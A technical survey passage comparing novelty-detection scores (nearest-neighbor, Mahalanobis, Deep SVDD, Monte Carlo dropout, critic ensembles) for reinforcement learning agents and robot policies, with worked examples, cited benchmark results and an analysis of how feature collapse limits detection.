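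Scaling embeddings to length 1 is optional. It makes the distance between them depend only on direction, because the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Sun and colleagues found scaling essential on image classifiers because familiar images had longer embeddings than novel ones, which put the familiar ones far apart. An agent's embeddings may not follow that pattern. If a novel state's activations were all double those of a familiar state, the distance between the two after scaling would be zero, even though the weighted sums behind the agent's action probabilities would also have doubled.

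### Choosing k and storing the data

If $k$ is too small, a few odd frames in the training data can make a whole region look familiar. If $k$ is too large, rare but familiar situations look novel. In the example above, each cluster has only five stored values. With $k = 6$, the sixth-nearest neighbor of the familiar frame at 0 is in the other cluster, so that frame scores 9.8, while the novel frame at 5 scores only 5.

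The right $k$ therefore depends on how many embeddings the detector stores. Sun and colleagues got their best results on a large image dataset with $k = 1000$, and with $k = 10$ when they kept a random 1% of the images. Detection was about as good with the small sample. The reason is that $r_k$ acts as a rough estimate of density. If $n$ stored embeddings vary in $d$ directions around a point $z$, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, the density there is about

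$$\hat p(z) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k^{\,d}}$$

Cutting $k$ and $n$ by the same factor leaves $r_k$ roughly unchanged.

Subsampling matters because storage grows with the data. An embedding of 512 activations takes about 2 kilobytes, so a million frames take 2 gigabytes, and all 2 billion training frames of the CoinRun agent would take 4 terabytes. A Gaussian in 50 dimensions needs only 1,325 numbers per action. Search time is less of a problem. With about a million stored images, Sun and colleagues' search added roughly 3 milliseconds to the network's own 7 milliseconds per image.

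### Distances in many dimensions

The density formula also shows why distances lose contrast in high dimensions. If one region is 1,000 times less dense than another, its $r_k$ is about 32 times larger when the embeddings vary in two directions, but only 15% larger when they vary in 50. The score still ranks the two regions correctly on average, but random variation between frames can easily hide a 15% difference.

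Euclidean distance also gives little weight to directions in which training frames barely vary, though Zhang and colleagues found such directions useful on Atari. Suppose an embedding has 49 directions with a standard deviation of 1 and a fiftieth with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a novel frame has typical values in the first 49 but is 0.5 from the mean in the fiftieth, that 50-standard-deviation shift adds 2,500 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. With 10,000 stored frames, the squared Euclidean distance to the nearest one would rise only from about 45 to 45.25. Rescaling the embeddings by their covariance before the search recovers the signal but brings back the problem of estimating a covariance.

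### Near-duplicate frames

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold using the distance from each stored embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among the others. This is reasonable for image datasets, where the images are mostly independent, but consecutive frames can be nearly identical. If a robot records 20 frames per second and pauses for a second, it leaves 20 nearly identical embeddings. With $k = 10$, each of them has ten very close neighbors from the same pause. A threshold based on those distances will be far too low, and an ordinary new episode will set off false alarms.

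To avoid this, the engineer can exclude neighbors from the same episode when setting the threshold, or hold out whole episodes. Even then, a state that the agent met only once, for a second, will count as familiar at deployment because the frames stored during that second give it enough neighbors. Storing fewer frames per second or requiring the neighbors to come from different episodes helps.

### Deep SVDD

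Deep SVDD (Ruff et al., 2018) replaces the stored embeddings with a small trained network. It is a one-class method, so it learns only from familiar examples. *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) also frames novelty detection for reinforcement learning agents as a one-class problem.

When Deep SVDD runs on an agent's features, the agent's weights stay frozen and a second network $g$, with weights $W$, takes the embedding as input. Training pulls the outputs for familiar states toward a center $c$:

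$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert g_W(f(o_i)) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

The second term penalizes large weights. The center $c$ is usually the average output of the untrained network on the familiar data, and it then stays fixed. The novelty score is the squared distance $\lVert g_W(f(o)) - c \rVert^2$. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) use this score in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* to decide when an agent should hand control to an expert. They fit versions of it on the agent's hidden features, its action probabilities, the raw observations and every combination of these.

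The objective has a trivial solution in which $g$ outputs $c$ for every input. The first term is then zero, and every state, familiar or novel, gets a score of zero. A network with bias terms (constants added at each layer) can reach this solution by setting its other weights to zero. The standard precaution is to remove the bias terms, but this may not be enough on an agent's embedding, because an activation that hardly changes across familiar states can act as a bias.

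Suppose the familiar embeddings have the form $(1, x)$, where $x$ varies around zero, and the center is $c = 3$. A linear network without a bias can compute three times the first activation and ignore the second. Its output is 3 for every familiar state. A novel state at $(1, 100)$ also gets an output of 3, and so a score of zero. A real Deep SVDD network has several layers, and training usually stops before it collapses this completely, but ignoring whatever varies among familiar states still lowers the training loss.

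Deep SVDD also can't recover information that the agent discarded. If two observations have the same embedding, $g$ receives the same input for both and gives them the same score. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores have the same limit. When Trinh and colleagues fitted Deep SVDD to their CoinRun agent's features, it could detect a displaced coin only if the coin's position changed those features.

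| Score | What the detector stores | What it assumes | A novel state it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | A mean and a covariance per action | Each action's embeddings form one ellipsoidal cluster | One in a gap between two clusters |
| Nearest-neighbor | The embeddings, or a sample of them | Familiar states have $k$ stored neighbors nearby in ordinary distance | One that moves only in directions with very little variation |
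| Deep SVDD | A small network and a center | A mapping that is nearly constant on familiar states changes on novel ones | One that moves only in directions the small network ignores |

### Tests on a reinforcement learning agent

Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbor distance beat Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers. This result may not hold for agents, because a classifier learns to group images by label, while training for reward may arrange the embeddings differently. Few studies have tested this directly on agents.

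*DR-MPC* (Han, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) used a nearest-neighbor detector while a robot learned to follow a path among moving people. A state counted as familiar if its 100th closest neighbor in the agent's embedding space was no farther away than the average distance between two successive states. In an unfamiliar state, the robot checked its next action against a simple forecast of where people would walk, and a hand-written rule replaced the action if it looked unsafe.

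In simulation, over ten training runs of 37,500 steps each, the version with the detector did better early in training. By the end the two versions were nearly equal, succeeding 58% of the time with the detector and 57% without it. The experiment shows that the whole safety system helped an inexperienced agent, but not how well the detector recognized novel states. Han and colleagues report no AUROC, nor did they test a version that ran the safety check in every state, which would need no detector and might have worked as well.

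The embeddings also changed as the agent learned, much as they did when Zhang and colleagues ran their detector during training. In the real-world run, the share of states counted as familiar briefly spiked at about 5,000 steps. Han and colleagues attribute the spike to shifting embeddings, which made rare states hard to identify. They got better results by starting with a third of the normal threshold and relaxing it gradually.

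A language model trained by reinforcement learning provides a more indirect test. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) adds a bonus for unusual correct answers, measuring how unusual each one is by its average distance to its 16 nearest neighbors in the model's final-layer features. The model averaged 47.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.6% without a bonus and 48.1% with a bonus similar to a Mahalanobis distance. These figures measure how useful each bonus was for learning, and a score that helps learning may not detect novelty well.

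### Tests on robot policies trained by imitation

More evidence comes from vision-language-action models, large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction as input and mostly learn by imitating demonstrations. The tests also measure whether a score predicts task failure, so flagging a novel state that the robot handles well does not count as a success.

O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, compared several scores on one such policy. The policy's vision encoder turns images into features, which pass through a language model before a final network chooses the actions. They tested the policy on two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks with a two-armed robot, and averaged the AUROCs over the four settings.

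| Score | Features | AUROC per episode | AUROC per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor, $k = 10$ | Vision encoder | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Mahalanobis | Vision encoder | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Nearest-neighbor, $k = 10$ | Language model output | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Nearest-neighbor distance clearly beat the Gaussian fit on the same features, but the choice of layer made a bigger difference. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, features taken after the language model gave an AUROC of 0.31, so successful episodes tended to score as more novel than failed ones. The type of failure also mattered. Nearest-neighbor distance on the vision features reached 0.94 on a task with an ethernet connector but only 0.66 on one with a pen lid. In the pen lid task, the robot often grasped the lid correctly and then let it slip, which is hard to see.

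*SAFE* (2025) reports a much smaller advantage for nearest neighbors. It tests final-layer features from several policies on simulated tasks. On tasks the detectors had seen, the average AUROC was 0.81 for nearest-neighbor distance and 0.80 for Mahalanobis distance. On new tasks, the figures were 0.70 and 0.67. Using the angle between embeddings instead of ordinary distance raised the nearest-neighbor average on new tasks to 0.74, but most of that gain came from one policy, OpenVLA, whose AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.69. Ordinary distance did slightly better on another policy, so whether scaling embeddings to length 1 helps depends on the network.

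These scores subtract the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes, so they don't measure novelty alone. A state unlike anything in either set can still score low if it is about equally far from both. The distance baselines in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also use examples of failure.

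There is less evidence on whether a trained one-class network improves on simple distances. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) tested random network distillation rather than Deep SVDD, but both methods train an extra network on familiar features. In random network distillation, the extra network learns to imitate a fixed random network, and its error is the novelty score. On six real robot tasks with one policy, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.92 for random network distillation and 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance. With another policy, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively. Fitting the extra network took 153 minutes, compared with 70 for the Mahalanobis score.

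Episode length can distort all of these comparisons. O'Mahoney and Havoutis found that distances from the training data grew during both successful and failed episodes, probably because final states are more varied than initial ones. In LIBERO, successful episodes end when the robot succeeds, while failed ones run until the time limit, so failures contain more late, high-scoring steps. *SAFE* therefore compares episodes of the same task at equal lengths, since a detector that only counted steps could otherwise distinguish successes from failures perfectly.

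In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured how common this problem is for detectors that use states rather than policy embeddings. They took episodes with no anomaly and labelled the later steps as if one had occurred. Eight of 15 detectors appeared to detect the nonexistent anomaly. They solve this by running each altered episode alongside an unaltered one with the same random seed and comparing the two scores at the same time step.

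## Can dropout in a value network reveal unfamiliar states?

Monte Carlo dropout gives a novelty score without comparing a new state's embedding with stored data. It randomly disables units in the agent's value network and measures how much the value estimate changes. The hope is that the estimate varies more in unfamiliar states than in states the agent trained on.

### How random masks produce a score

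Dropout is a training technique against overfitting that switches off each hidden unit with some small probability. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. For a single observation $o$, the program runs the Q-network $T$ times with a new random mask each time, which gives $T$ estimates $\hat Q_1, \dots, \hat Q_T$ of the value of the chosen action $a$. The novelty score is their variance:

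$$U(o,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat Q_t^2 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat Q_t\Bigr)^2$$

Here is an invented example with five passes:

| State | Q-values from five passes | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.8, 10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 6, 13, 9, 15, 7 | 10 | 12 |

The average estimate is 10 in both states, so only the spread tells them apart.

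It isn't obvious why the spread should be larger in an unfamiliar state. The simplest case is a network that applies dropout only to the embedding. Each activation $f_j$ stays on with probability $p$, the network divides the surviving activations by $p$ to keep the average unchanged, and the output weights for the action are $w_j$. The variance over all possible masks is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat Q) = \frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_j^2 f_j(o)^2$$

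This is a weighted squared length of the embedding. It contains no comparison with the training data, which can affect the score only through the weights. They do have some effect, because training with dropout penalizes spread. If $y$ is the value the network should predict, the expected squared error over masks is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat Q - y)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat Q] - y\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat Q)$$

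Training therefore lowers the variance on familiar states, but nothing raises it on unfamiliar ones. Suppose $p = 0.95$, both output weights are 1, and a familiar state has the embedding $(4,4)$, which gives a variance of about 1.7. A novel state that barely activates the network, with the embedding $(1,0)$, has a variance of about 0.05, so it looks far more familiar. Dropout in earlier layers complicates the formula but doesn't remove this problem.

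### The Bayesian reading

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gives the theoretical case for the method. A Bayesian treatment of a network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, which narrows as data rule out possible weights. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for large networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout approximately fits such a posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a type of probability distribution over functions. Applying a random mask then amounts to drawing one plausible network from the posterior, and the variance across masks measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce. Their full predictive variance also includes a constant for noise in the data, which doesn't affect the ranking of states.

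In an extrapolation test on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the spread of predictions kept growing far from the training data in a network with rectified units, but stayed bounded in one with tanh units. The formula for the embedding is consistent with this, since tanh activations lie between −1 and 1 and the variance therefore can't exceed $\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_j^2$.

Their reinforcement learning experiment tested exploration, not novelty detection. An agent with a dropout Q-network moved around a simple two-dimensional world, choosing each action from a single random pass through the network. After an initial random period, it reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions needed 175. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to it still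 sampling random moves. The spread of its value estimates had evidently not shrunk enough for it to settle on the best actions.

### Does the spread have to shrink?

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that dropout is a poor posterior because its spread need not shrink as data accumulate. The training loss is an average over examples, so copying every example 1,000 times changes neither the loss nor the best weights. If the dropout rate is fixed, the spread of the outputs stays the same too. A Bayesian posterior that counted the copies as new observations would become much narrower. For example, if we estimate an average from $n$ noisy measurements, the variance of the estimate falls roughly as $1/n$.

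The proof also keeps the penalty on large weights fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, that penalty should shrink as the dataset grows, so an engineer who followed the derivation exactly could get different weights after duplicating the data, although the dropout rate would still not change.

The objection is serious for exploration, where an agent needs to know when it has seen enough, but less so for novelty detection, which only needs novel states to score higher than familiar ones. In the example with five passes, variances of 0.02 and 12 would separate the two states even if neither ever fell. Copying the whole dataset leaves the average loss unchanged, but visiting one state more often than others changes it, so dropout can in principle respond to how common a state was.

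Osband and colleagues raise another problem that is specific to value networks. A Q-network learns from targets that contain its own estimate for the next state. Suppose state A always leads to state B with no reward, and ignore discounting. An agent that is unsure about the value of B should be equally unsure about A. But if $X$ is the estimate for A, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ is an independent estimate for B, with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$, then

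$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X-Y)^2\bigr] = (\mu-\mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

Training minimizes this by setting $\sigma$ to zero, so the agent becomes certain about A while remaining unsure about B. This is a flaw in an estimate of value uncertainty, but it could help a novelty detector. Suppose the agent has passed through A and B many times but has rarely tried some of the actions available in B, so it is still unsure how valuable B is. Because A leads to B, a correct estimate of value uncertainty could also be high in A, and a detector that relied on it could flag A as novel even though A is familiar.

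Concrete dropout, which Gal, Hron and Kendall proposed in 2017, learns a separate dropout rate for each layer instead of using a fixed rate. Gradient descent can't adjust the rate of on-or-off masks, so the method uses mask values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1 and usually lie close to 0 or 1. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation as data grow, but note that it doesn't guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. Concrete dropout looked promising for reinforcement learning, where the data change as the agent improves and no single hand-picked rate is likely to suit all of training.

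### Dropout against bootstrapped heads

In 2019, Sedlmeier and colleagues compared plain and concrete dropout with a small ensemble. The agent moved around a 12-by-4 grid with a wall between the left and right halves. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. In training, it always started on the left with the goal on the right. The novel environment swapped the start and goal sides. Both dropout networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and made 10 passes per state, and the plain version kept each unit on with probability 0.95.

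The alternative was a bootstrapped network, in which ten output layers, called heads, share the same hidden layers. A random mask determines which heads train on each experience, so each head learns from different data. The novelty score is the variance of the ten heads' estimates. One version also gave the heads the prior functions that Osband and colleagues had proposed. A prior function is a random network that training never changes. Its output is added to the head's trainable output, so head $k$ estimates $h_k(o) + p_k(o)$, where $p_k$ is the prior function. On familiar states, $h_k$ learns to compensate for $p_k$, and the heads agree. On unfamiliar states it may not, and the differences between the prior functions then make the estimates differ. Osband and colleagues point out that without prior functions, an ensemble trained on data with no rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere,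 including in states the agent has never visited.

Over 10,000 training episodes, the spread of the bootstrapped heads fell in the training environment and was always higher in the swapped one, as hoped. The prior functions widened the gap. The spread of the dropout networks was unreliable. It sometimes rose in the training environment as the agent gained experience. Early on it was often higher in the swapped environment, but the order later reversed, so a detector would have scored familiar states as more novel than unfamiliar ones. Learning the dropout rate did not fix this.

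Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, flagged a state as unfamiliar when its uncertainty score exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at the mean uncertainty over the training data plus one standard deviation and recalculated it during training. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar states would exceed this threshold, far more than would exceed the 99th percentile that Haider and colleagues used.

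The researchers made the grid gradually more novel by moving the range of starting positions one column right and the range of goals one column left in each new version. They also used LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. In training the pad was always toward the upper left, and later versions moved it step by step toward the lower right. The concrete dropout networks now made 40 or 80 passes per state.

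The results are F1 scores, which are harmonic means of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of novel states detected).

| Score | Grid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |
| Bootstrapped heads, with or without priors | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |

The bootstrapped scores generally improved as the environment differed more from training, but the concrete dropout scores did not. On the grid, the heads' spread also rose as the agent's return fell. With concrete dropout, the spread dropped sharply between two versions although the agent did worse.

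F1 scores are hard to interpret here because they depend on $q$, the share of novel states in the test. A detector that always raises an alarm gets an F1 of $2q/(1+q)$, which is 0.667 if half the states are novel and 0.889 if 80% are. The samples came from whole episodes, so an agent that wandered around in an unfamiliar grid would have added novel states and raised the score of any detector that often raised alarms. The lowest bootstrapped score, 0.674, might therefore be little better than that of a constant alarm. It came from the mildest change, where four of the five possible goal columns also occurred in training, so many of the "novel" states weren't really novel.

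Even allowing for these caveats, concrete dropout did poorly on LunarLander. If at least half the test states were novel, a detector that flagged every state as novel would have scored higher. Sedlmeier and colleagues point to an explanation from earlier work on image classifiers. Different dropout masks produce networks that are all parts of one trained network, so they vary less than the members of an ensemble, and dropout also reduces each network's capacity.

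### A benchmark with less clear results

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared dropout with ensembles and with DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Their agents learned to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), swing up a pendulum and play the video game Pong. For the two physical tasks, they made novel environments by changing quantities such as gravity or pole length, and for Pong they corrupted the images. They tested detection only on versions in which the trained agent failed.

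The paper's main results give each method's best AUROC out of several trials, which favors methods whose results vary a lot. DropConnect reached 0.987 on CartPole with a pole four times as long, for example, but averaged 0.880 over five trials. The averages tell a more modest story:

| Changed environment | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, pole 4 times as long | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |
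| CartPole, stronger gravity | 0.69 (5 times) | 0.82 (8 times) | 0.77 (10 times) |
| Pendulum, gravity 5 times as strong | 0.66 | 0.59 | – |
| Pendulum, 5 times as long | 0.61 | 0.64 | – |
| Pendulum, 5 times as heavy | 0.68 | 0.60 | – |
| Pendulum, a tenth as long | – | – | 0.60 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro call dropout the best method on the pendulum, but they tested it on longer and heavier pendulums and the ensemble on shorter and lighter ones, so the scores aren't comparable. The only like-for-like comparison with an ensemble on the physical tasks was against DropConnect, and the two tied. On Pong, where they did not test plain dropout, the ensemble's best trials scored clearly higher on blurred and pixelated images (0.910 against 0.707 for one level of motion blur). DropConnect scored higher on mild random noise, although they write that the ensemble won on every kind of corruption.

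Scores on the physical tasks may be low partly because a change in gravity doesn't alter any single observation. The network receives positions and speeds, and a pole falling unusually fast passes through many states that also occur in training.

The agent also has to train with dropout for its spread to be meaningful. In their benchmark, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro had trouble finding a dropout rate at which their agents could still learn the task. Anyone who wants to monitor an agent that trained without dropout this way would have to retrain it.

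### Distance and density in the latent space

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) were less favorable to ensembles in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained deep Q-networks (DQN, a standard value-based algorithm) on CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing its tip up to a given height. They tested dropout with 80 passes, an ensemble of 80 networks, and two methods that measure how far a state's internal representation is from those seen in training.

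Deep kernel learning passes the observation through an encoder, a network that outputs a vector $z$, and then through a Gaussian process for each action. The Gaussian process compares $z$ with a set of learned reference points using a kernel, a measure of similarity that falls toward zero with distance. If $k(z)$ is the vector of similarities and $C$ is a matrix that depends on the reference points, the variance of the Q-value is

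$$\sigma^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - k(z)^\top C\, k(z)$$

Far from every reference point, all the similarities approach zero and the variance approaches its maximum, $\kappa(z,z)$. With a single reference point, no noise and the kernel $e^{-d^2/2}$, the variance is $1 - e^{-d^2}$. It is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3.

A posterior network uses density instead of distance. It also encodes the observation as a vector, and a normalizing flow (a network that learns a probability density) estimates how common such vectors were in training. The method converts this density into a number $n$, which acts as a count of relevant past observations, and uses it to weigh the network's prediction $\chi$ against a deliberately vague prior:

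$$\chi^{\text{post}} = \frac{n^{\text{prior}}\chi^{\text{prior}} + n\,\chi}{n^{\text{prior}} + n}$$

Charpentier and colleagues set $n^{\text{prior}} = 1$. Suppose the prior value of one parameter is 100 and the network predicts 4. In a common state with $n = 99$, the result is about 5. In a rare state with $n = 0.01$, it is about 99, which is close to the vague prior, so the uncertainty is high.

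Both methods resemble the distance scores computed on an already trained agent's embeddings, but they train the encoder and the uncertainty model together, so the features may differ from those of an ordinary agent.

The researchers created the novel class by replacing every observation with Gaussian noise of unit variance. They measured AUROC at 20 points during training and repeated everything with five random seeds. Deep kernel learning and posterior networks detected the noise very well on all three tasks, while dropout and the ensemble did poorly. A search over settings on CartPole suggests that bad tuning did not cause the poor results. Dropout improved only slightly with more passes, the dropout rate made little difference, and ensembles of 10 to 80 networks performed about equally.

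The noise was easy to spot, which makes the failure of dropout and the ensemble more striking. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. About 79% of angles drawn from a normal distribution with unit variance exceed that limit, so a simple threshold on the raw pole angle would have caught about that share of the noise states. The success of the other two methods is less impressive for the same reason, and it doesn't show that they would detect a moved coin or any other change that leaves each observation looking plausible.

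The theory behind them has a similar limit. Charpentier and colleagues prove that both methods become highly uncertain as an input grows without bound, provided the encoder uses rectified units and its weights satisfy a certain condition. The encoded vector then also grows without bound and moves arbitrarily far from every reference point. The proof doesn't cover novel inputs of ordinary size, which an encoder can still map close to familiar ones.

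Only the posterior network's uncertainty fell during training, yet deep kernel learning detected the noise well. This supports the view that a score such as the spread can rank states correctly without shrinking as data is added.

### Why the verdicts on ensembles differ

All of these studies found dropout weak or unreliable. They disagree about ensembles, which worked for Sedlmeier and colleagues, gave mixed results in the 2021 benchmark, and failed for Charpentier and colleagues. Charpentier and colleagues did not use prior functions, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the bootstrapped heads on the grid worked without them.

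The ensembles' behavior on familiar states is a better clue. The spread of the bootstrapped heads fell during training, while that of Charpentier and colleagues' ensemble rose or never settled. If familiar states already have a high score, novel ones can't stand out. Ten heads on shared hidden layers use the same features, so their outputs can differ less than those of 80 separate networks, each with its own estimates of the future. This explanation is only plausible, since neither team tested both designs.

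The grid also gave ensembles an advantage. Its observation marks the goal's position with a 1 in a map that is otherwise zero, and in training the goal never appeared on the left. The weights for the left squares therefore received no updates and, unless a penalty shrank them, kept their random initial values. A goal on the left sends an arbitrary signal through the network, and the ensemble's heads will probably respond to it differently because they were not trained on it. Camera images and joint angles have few inputs that are always zero in training, so they would largely lack this source of disagreement.

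Testing both kinds of ensemble on both kinds of novelty would settle much of this, but the evidence would still come from small networks on simple tasks. The grid, CartPole and LunarLander tests used hidden layers of 64 to 128 units, and their results, from 2019 to 2022, may not carry over to larger agents.

### Critic disagreement and changed dynamics

More recently, *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of critics to detect a change in the physics of the environment. Its method, UARL, is used to decide whether a robot policy trained in simulation is ready for the real world. UARL computes the variance of the critics' Q-values on a small set of recordings from the target environment. If the variance is too high, the engineer widens the range of simulated conditions, for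 example by varying the robot's mass more, and continues training.

The theoretical argument is that changed dynamics change the true Q-values, and that the variance of the critics will reveal the change. The proof of the first part has a gap. It derives an upper bound on the effect of the new dynamics on a single update of the values, then treats it as a lower bound. The conclusion that any change in the dynamics must change the true values is false in general. For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$ under any dynamics.

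A more basic problem is that a change in the true values doesn't alter the outputs of critics that have already been trained. A critic's output depends on its weights and on the state and action it receives. Suppose a robot is standing still when someone adds a heavy load, and the joint readings stay the same. Two critics that output 50 and 51 before the load will output 50 and 51 after it, so their variance remains 0.25. Suppose the true value falls from 50.5 to 30. The paper itself splits the critics' average squared error into two terms, where $\mu$ is their mean, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $Q^{\text{true}}$ is the true value:

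$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q^{\text{true}} - Q_i\bigr)^2 = \sigma^2 + \bigl(\mu - Q^{\text{true}}\bigr)^2$$

In the example, the error rises from 0.25 to 420.5, and the whole increase is in the last term, which no one can compute without knowing the true value. High variance implies a high error, but the error can also be high when the variance is low.

Critic disagreement can still respond to new dynamics indirectly. A loaded robot may sag or stumble into positions it never reached in training, and the critics may disagree about those positions. The method is then detecting unfamiliar states, so it misses the change as long as the states look normal. A score can detect changed dynamics directly only if it compares the agent's prediction with what happened next.

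UARL also trains its critics on examples of altered physics. On data $D$ from the ordinary simulation, each critic learns to match its usual target $y_i$, the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. On data $D'$ from a simulation with changed parameters, an extra term penalizes it for matching:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q_i - y_i)^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\Bigl[\exp\bigl(-(Q_i - y_i)^2/2\delta^2\bigr)\Bigr]$$

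This term pushes each critic away from its own target but not from the other critics. With $\delta = 0.01$, the value Danesh and colleagues use, a critic only 0.05 from its target has almost no penalty left. Two critics can both end up 0.05 too high and still give exactly the same value. UARL's experiments on simulated robots used only two critics, so the variance there is a quarter of the squared difference between their values.

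The method nevertheless did well in the reported tests. On a simulated four-legged robot with altered mass, UARL consistently separated familiar from unfamiliar conditions, while several other ensemble methods were inconsistent or failed. The variance also fell as the return in the target environment rose. That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only three rounds of training. Any quantity that fell steadily during training would also show the same pattern.

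The team also tried UARL on ANYmal-D, a real four-legged robot. They recorded 10 runs with a safe policy and computed the variance of the new policy's critics on them. When the new policy had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, the variance was above the threshold, so UARL rejected the policy. After further training with up to 3 kg, the variance fell below the threshold and UARL approved it. Using the approved policy and carrying a 3 kg load, the robot completed every 60-second walk on concrete, carpet and terrazzo. These trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the rejected one would have failed.

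## What information does training for control keep and discard?

Every score described so far depends on what the agent's network keeps of an observation. If training has erased the difference between a novel state and a familiar one, a better distance measure can't recover it.

### Same embedding, same score

Two observations with the same embedding always get the same novelty score, because the score has the form $s(o) = h(f(o))$, where $f(o)$ is the embedding and $h$ is the detector's calculation.

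A similar argument covers a whole set of novel observations. Suppose a change in the environment leaves the distribution of embeddings as it was. Let $S$ be the score of a random familiar observation and $S'$ the score of a random novel one. Both come from applying $h$ to independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing, and $P(S' > S) = P(S > S')$. These two probabilities and $P(S' = S)$ add up to 1. Therefore

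$$\text{AUROC} = P(S' > S) + \tfrac12 P(S' = S) = \tfrac12$$

A change can move every embedding and still be undetectable from the embeddings if their distribution stays the same. For example, if half the familiar states have an embedding of 0 and half have 1, swapping the two values doesn't change the distribution, so no score computed from the embeddings can do better than chance.

Usually the two distributions overlap only partly. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of embeddings. At any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most $\delta$, which limits the AUROC to $\tfrac12 + \delta - \tfrac12\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the AUROC can be at most 0.595.

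The limit applies to scores computed from a single embedding. A detector that compares successive embeddings might detect familiar states that occur in an impossible order. Dropout in earlier layers can also avoid the limit, because two observations with the same embedding in the full network may have different embeddings when some units are dropped.

Feature collapse is the mapping of different inputs to the same or nearly the same embedding. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) found that deep kernel learning without constraints maps distant inputs onto the features of training points. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives feature collapse as one reason why distance and density scores can fail. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024)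 states that overlapping features make detection "impossible in principle". That is true only of complete overlap, since partial overlap lowers the best achievable detection performance without making detection impossible.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to classify images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped heavily.

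A low AUROC can come from overlapping features or from a detector that fails to separate them, so Li and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. They trained a linear "oracle" on larger classifiers' features of familiar and novel images, using labels that no real detector would have. On the harder datasets, even the oracle couldn't fully separate familiar images from novel ones. The team treats its remaining error as irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might reduce it a little. They also found that using the novel images to choose the best principal components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The components that worked best for one kind of novelty did worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance.

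### The assembly line

Garcin and colleagues describe a task simple enough to show exactly how much information an agent needs to keep. The agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It sees the specifications, the parts on the line and the part it is inspecting. A correct decision earns more than a mistake, and the episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part. Levels differ in the specifications and in the number and order of the parts.

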